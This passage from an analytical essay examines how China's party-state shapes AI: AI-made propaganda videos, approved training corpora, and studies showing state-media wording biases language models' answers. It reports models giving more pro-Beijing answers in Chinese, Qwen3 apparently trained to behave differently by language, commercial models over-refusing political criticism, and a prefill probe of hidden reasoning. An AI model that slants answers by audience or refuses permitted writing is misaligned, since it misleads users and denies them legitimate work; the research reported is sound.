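Some AI propaganda spreads widely, even if most of it fails. Zheng's *Iran war* (2026) reports that CCTV's Iran film got nearly a million likes within hours. Alicja Bachulska of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Zheng that AI makes official narratives "much more palatable" to local audiences. Chen's *White eagles and Persian cats* reports that the film also prompted a wave of sequels by ordinary users. The sequels are better evidence of interest than the likes, because they take effort to make and are harder to fake. Some engagement is certainly fake. DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026) found inauthentic accounts on X promoting a Chinese state broadcaster's video after the American operation in Venezuela.

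Formats are improving as well. In July 2026 Anhui's provincial satellite channel began showing a costume drama made entirely with AI, in 20 ten-minute episodes, every evening at 9.50. 서 (2026) says in *中 지상파 입성한 AI 드라마*, a South Korean newspaper report, that it was the first such series on a provincial satellite channel and proved more popular than live-action drama. The series carries an "AI-made" label, as the Hunan news did. Viewers seem to mind the label much less on fiction, which could help propagandists who use allegory.

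If a video costs very little, a studio can afford nine flops for each success, roughly the rate among commercial AI dramas. Low costs help less with approval, because someone still has to clear all ten videos, and a cautious official may reject the unusual one that would have worked. Flops can also damage an outlet's reputation, because a viewer who has seen CGTN post "slop" has less reason to click next time.

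ICC accounts run less of that risk because most of them hide who is behind them. They may not need many likes either. Haime and colleagues point out that posts with hardly any engagement still fill feeds and search results by volume alone. Bandurski has doubts about the ICCs, but he worries that a flood of "shoddy and insipid propaganda" could make reliable information about China harder to find.

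## The case that approved training data matters more than AI-made news and video

Some China-watchers think the party gains more when its wording gets into the text that language models learn from than when China Daily's AI studio makes another cartoon. A chatbot's answer goes to someone who has just asked for it, often with no source attached. An ICC's Facebook page has to catch the attention of people scrolling past, and even if the ICC leaves its name off, a suspicious reader can look up who runs the page. Viewers of the AI anchors in Hunan also knew which station to complain to. Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist quoted in Pierson and Wang's *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, says AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". He thinks people would feel differently about an answer if they knew it came from People's Daily, though some would like it better.

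For approved training data to work as propaganda, party text has to get into the models, change their answers, and then change what people think or write. The evidence is good for the first two steps and poor for the last.

### What the party supplies

In 2023, China's internet regulator issued interim measures for generative AI that require developers to use "legitimate" sources of training data and improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Colville points out in *China Chatbot 15* that most of this would look normal in any country, but that in Chinese law the party decides what counts as objective. A company that wants to release a public model must also tell the regulator how it labelled and vetted its data, and submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

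A non-binding industry standard allows up to five per cent "illegal" material in a data source. According to Colville, the limit is above zero because varied data makes a model more capable. The allowance also means that a Chinese model may contain accurate information about what happened at Tiananmen. The rules do more to change the proportions of material in the training data than to exclude any particular fact.

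State bodies also give developers text for training. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body under the regulator, released an approved dataset of about 50 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is less than one per cent of the size of CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of web text with 6.3 trillion tokens, so the approved set is too small to train a strong general model on its own.

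WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls") comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Pierson and Wang call it the largest of the Chinese datasets that foreign developers can download for free. It covers subjects from law to sport, and its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It also comes in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, where good text is scarcer than in English, so the same amount of WanJuan text probably has more effect. People's Daily has its own "mainstream values corpus", which passed 96 million texts by June 2026, according to State Media Monitor's profile of the newspaper, *People's Daily*. The newspaper's online arm earned 15 per cent of its 2025 revenue from data and information services, but it is unclear how much of that came from AI companies.

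These three are training corpora. The party has also paid for finished tools that people can question directly. An institute under the internet regulator built a language model on Xi Jinping's philosophy for internal use. It can answer questions, write reports and translate, according to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*. On 26 June, Xinhua launched a similar tool for a wider public, Xinhua Yudian, with functions for "theory learning", checking information and drafting articles (Xinhua, 2026). Reuters found in stock exchange filings that Xinhua's online subsidiary planned to invest over 1.1 billion yuan in it. That is roughly 900 times what Zhongke Wenge's average media customer paid in 2025.

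Neither tool hides its source, since anyone who opens Xinhua Yudian knows whose it is. But Xinhua Yudian may indirectly add to the supply of approved training data. Officials can use it to check that official documents quote Xi correctly. If they do, government websites, which language models are already trained on, will repeat his phrases more exactly.

A plan from China's National Data Administration also calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields by the end of 2028, and for sharing them worldwide. Much of this has little to do with propaganda. A dataset for self-driving cars, for example, does nothing for China's discourse power. Chinese AI companies are also short of good data, which is reason enough for much of the plan. Colville worries that the other datasets could let authoritarian states "dictate a chatbot's values".

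### "Since ancient times"

Colville's favourite example is the claim that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times", which Chinese officials and party media constantly repeat. If most of the text about Taiwan's history in a model's training data contains that phrase, the model is likely to use it in its answers. Opposing arguments may also be in the training data, but the model is less likely to include them, or will present them as one opinion beside a supposed fact.

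He tried a model that a Californian company had built on DeepSeek and evidently retrained to reduce its pro-Beijing bias. The retraining had partly worked, and the answers on Taiwan were more balanced. But when he asked why some Taiwanese do not believe Taiwan is part of China, the answer still stated as fact that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A trial version of DeepSeek that the American chip company Nvidia offered to businesses, apparently without any retraining, produced the same claim.

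The phrase is a poor answer to a question about people who reject it, so it looks like a habit from training. Colville could not tell whether the habit came from the huge corpus used at the start of training or from fine-tuning. He also did not know whether anyone could fully retrain such a model.

### Testing the effect of state media

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 more from the party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. Then they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX by comparing sequences of five words.

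About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share rose to between 3 and 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, and was highest for those that mentioned plenums of the party's Central Committee. The matching text has spread across the Chinese internet, and only 12 per cent of the documents containing it came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked Xinhua and every ministry would therefore still take in most of it.

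The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models came close to the original wording for 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, reports higher rates for newer models. Some of that rise may come from differences in the test, which allowed the newer models longer replies and gave them clearer instructions to continue the text.

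In the most useful experiment, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen almost no Chinese state media. They used scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on web text still described China as an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

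This is strong evidence that the text's wording matters, not only its language. It does not mean that 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers lean towards Beijing. Llama 2 was small and weak in Chinese, and it was trained on the state material last, which gives that material extra weight. The researchers say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles what companies do. The figure also counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it includes both completely different answers and those with a slightly kinder adjective.

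The researchers tested commercial models by comparing their answers in Chinese and English. If Chinese state media influence a model, its answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, both translated into one language, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent for other questions, which is about chance. When an AI model judged answers to the questions about China, it chose the Chinese one 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

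The team has since repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Model Audit* reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The smaller gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro is not reassuring, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China.

The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in the local language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, with more than one possible explanation. A model may be repeating what the state publishes, or its training data may contain very little criticism because the state suppressed it. Both are probably true in China, where suppression would keep criticism out of training data even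 if nobody downloaded WanJuan.

### A by-product of media control

Waight and colleagues studied newspaper and app articles written for Chinese readers, not approved datasets, which is the main weakness in using their research to support the case for approved data. They think the influence on foreign models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, also stresses that the research does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models.

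The same article describes another way political restrictions can spread. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. On average, they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. One refusal to make a flyer against Xi included a note that such criticism could be illegal in China. That looks more like misplaced caution about the law than a phrase learned from Xinhua's text.

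So the party has influenced foreign models without trying to. This supports the claim that training text matters, but it also suggests the special corpora matter less. If scripted news is already widespread on the Chinese web, another 50 billion approved tokens may add little in Chinese. They might add more in a language such as Thai, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without WanJuan.

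Chinese scholars complain that ICCs bore foreigners by publishing nearly identical material, but repetition helps when the material is used to train a language model. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal and words its main ideas consistently, as the party press largely does.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies' models are a more direct route, because the regulator can make demands of their developers. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of guidance. Some answers were what the report calls "hard propaganda", short statements in the language of a foreign ministry spokesman. "Soft propaganda" is harder to notice, because it looks like a normal chatbot answer but plays down criticism or presents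 it as cultural bias.

Alibaba's Qwen models matter most because so many people build on them. They were the base for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. Qwen2.5 seemed fairly open at first and could discuss Tiananmen, but it followed the party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Its English answers aggressively defended Beijing's record in Xinjiang, while its Thai and Hindi answers cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

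That last result is hard to explain by the training corpus alone. English text about Xinjiang is full of criticism, so a model that only reflected its training text should be more critical in English. More likely, somebody trained Qwen3 to be careful in the language most foreigners use. Colville and colleagues also found almost no guidance in DeepSeek's R1-Zero but some of the highest levels in its R1-0528. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so most of the difference must have come from later training.

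If so, fine-tuning examples may matter more than the giant corpora. These examples are also training data covered by China's rules, but a company can write them itself, without People's Daily's 96 million texts.

The researchers also tried to expose the instructions behind Qwen3's answers. They wrote the opening line of its hidden reasoning, about remembering its fine-tuning on China, and let the model continue. It produced a list of rules, such as keeping answers positive and avoiding criticism. The list is suggestive, but the opening line had already implied that there were rules, and language models are good at generating a plausible list whether or not the rules exist.

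Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants, built its model on Qwen2.5, and the model retained some of Qwen's tendencies. Asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations beside Beijing's denials, and one answer leaned toward supporting the Chinese government's position. When the researchers asked about the disputed Senkaku Islands using only the Japanese name, the answer acknowledged Japan's control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer included the claim that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times. The harm may be small, since Abeja intends its models for factories and offices, where few people will ask about Xinjiang. But a customer who did ask would have little reason to suspect a Japanese product of favoring Beijing.

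Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave the most encouraging results. Without web access, Kimi-K2-Thinking kept close to official positions. The version on the company's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, drawing on Human Rights Watch and even ASPI. On Xinjiang and China's reputation, it began to use foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Web access can therefore correct much of the bias from training, unless the company's filter blocks the answer.

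Search doesn't always help, though. When NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on DeepSeek, answered questions about China's human rights reputation, it drew on two Indonesian newspapers that had signed cooperation agreements with Chinese state media groups. A model that searches will find whatever is free and plentiful, and party media rarely charge readers. This makes it difficult to rank training data above AI-made news, because the same news can enter a chatbot's answers through search and the next model through training.

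The tests in *Guided Intelligence* are small, so "none was free" means only that each company's models failed somewhere. In ASPI's tests of December 2025, Robin and colleagues showed Chinese models more than 200 images likely to be sensitive in China and found censorship at several layers of the systems. This supports the view that the problem goes deeper than a website filter, but the tests mainly examined what models withhold, whereas CMP was also interested in what they promote. The best numerical support comes from Waight and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answers more pro-China for 99 per cent of their prompts.

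### Do the answers change anyone's mind?

None of these studies measured readers' opinions. Waight and colleagues cite a good deal of research by others that found AI can persuade people. They fear that hiding the state's role in a message could make it even more persuasive, but they did not test this.

It is unclear how much an occasional slanted sentence about Taiwan would influence users. A chatbot's one-sided summary isn't necessarily an argument for anything, and most users probably seldom ask about Chinese politics.

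Those who do ask may be easier to influence than people arguing about domestic politics, many of whom already have firm views. Someone who asks a chatbot who governed Taiwan in the seventeenth century may have nothing to compare the answer with.

Chatbots can also spread party wording without persuading their users. In a sample of political queries that people had put to ChatGPT in Chinese, Waight and colleagues found that half were requests to write something, mostly for school or work. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT may not believe it, but the teacher still reads the party's phrases under the student's name.
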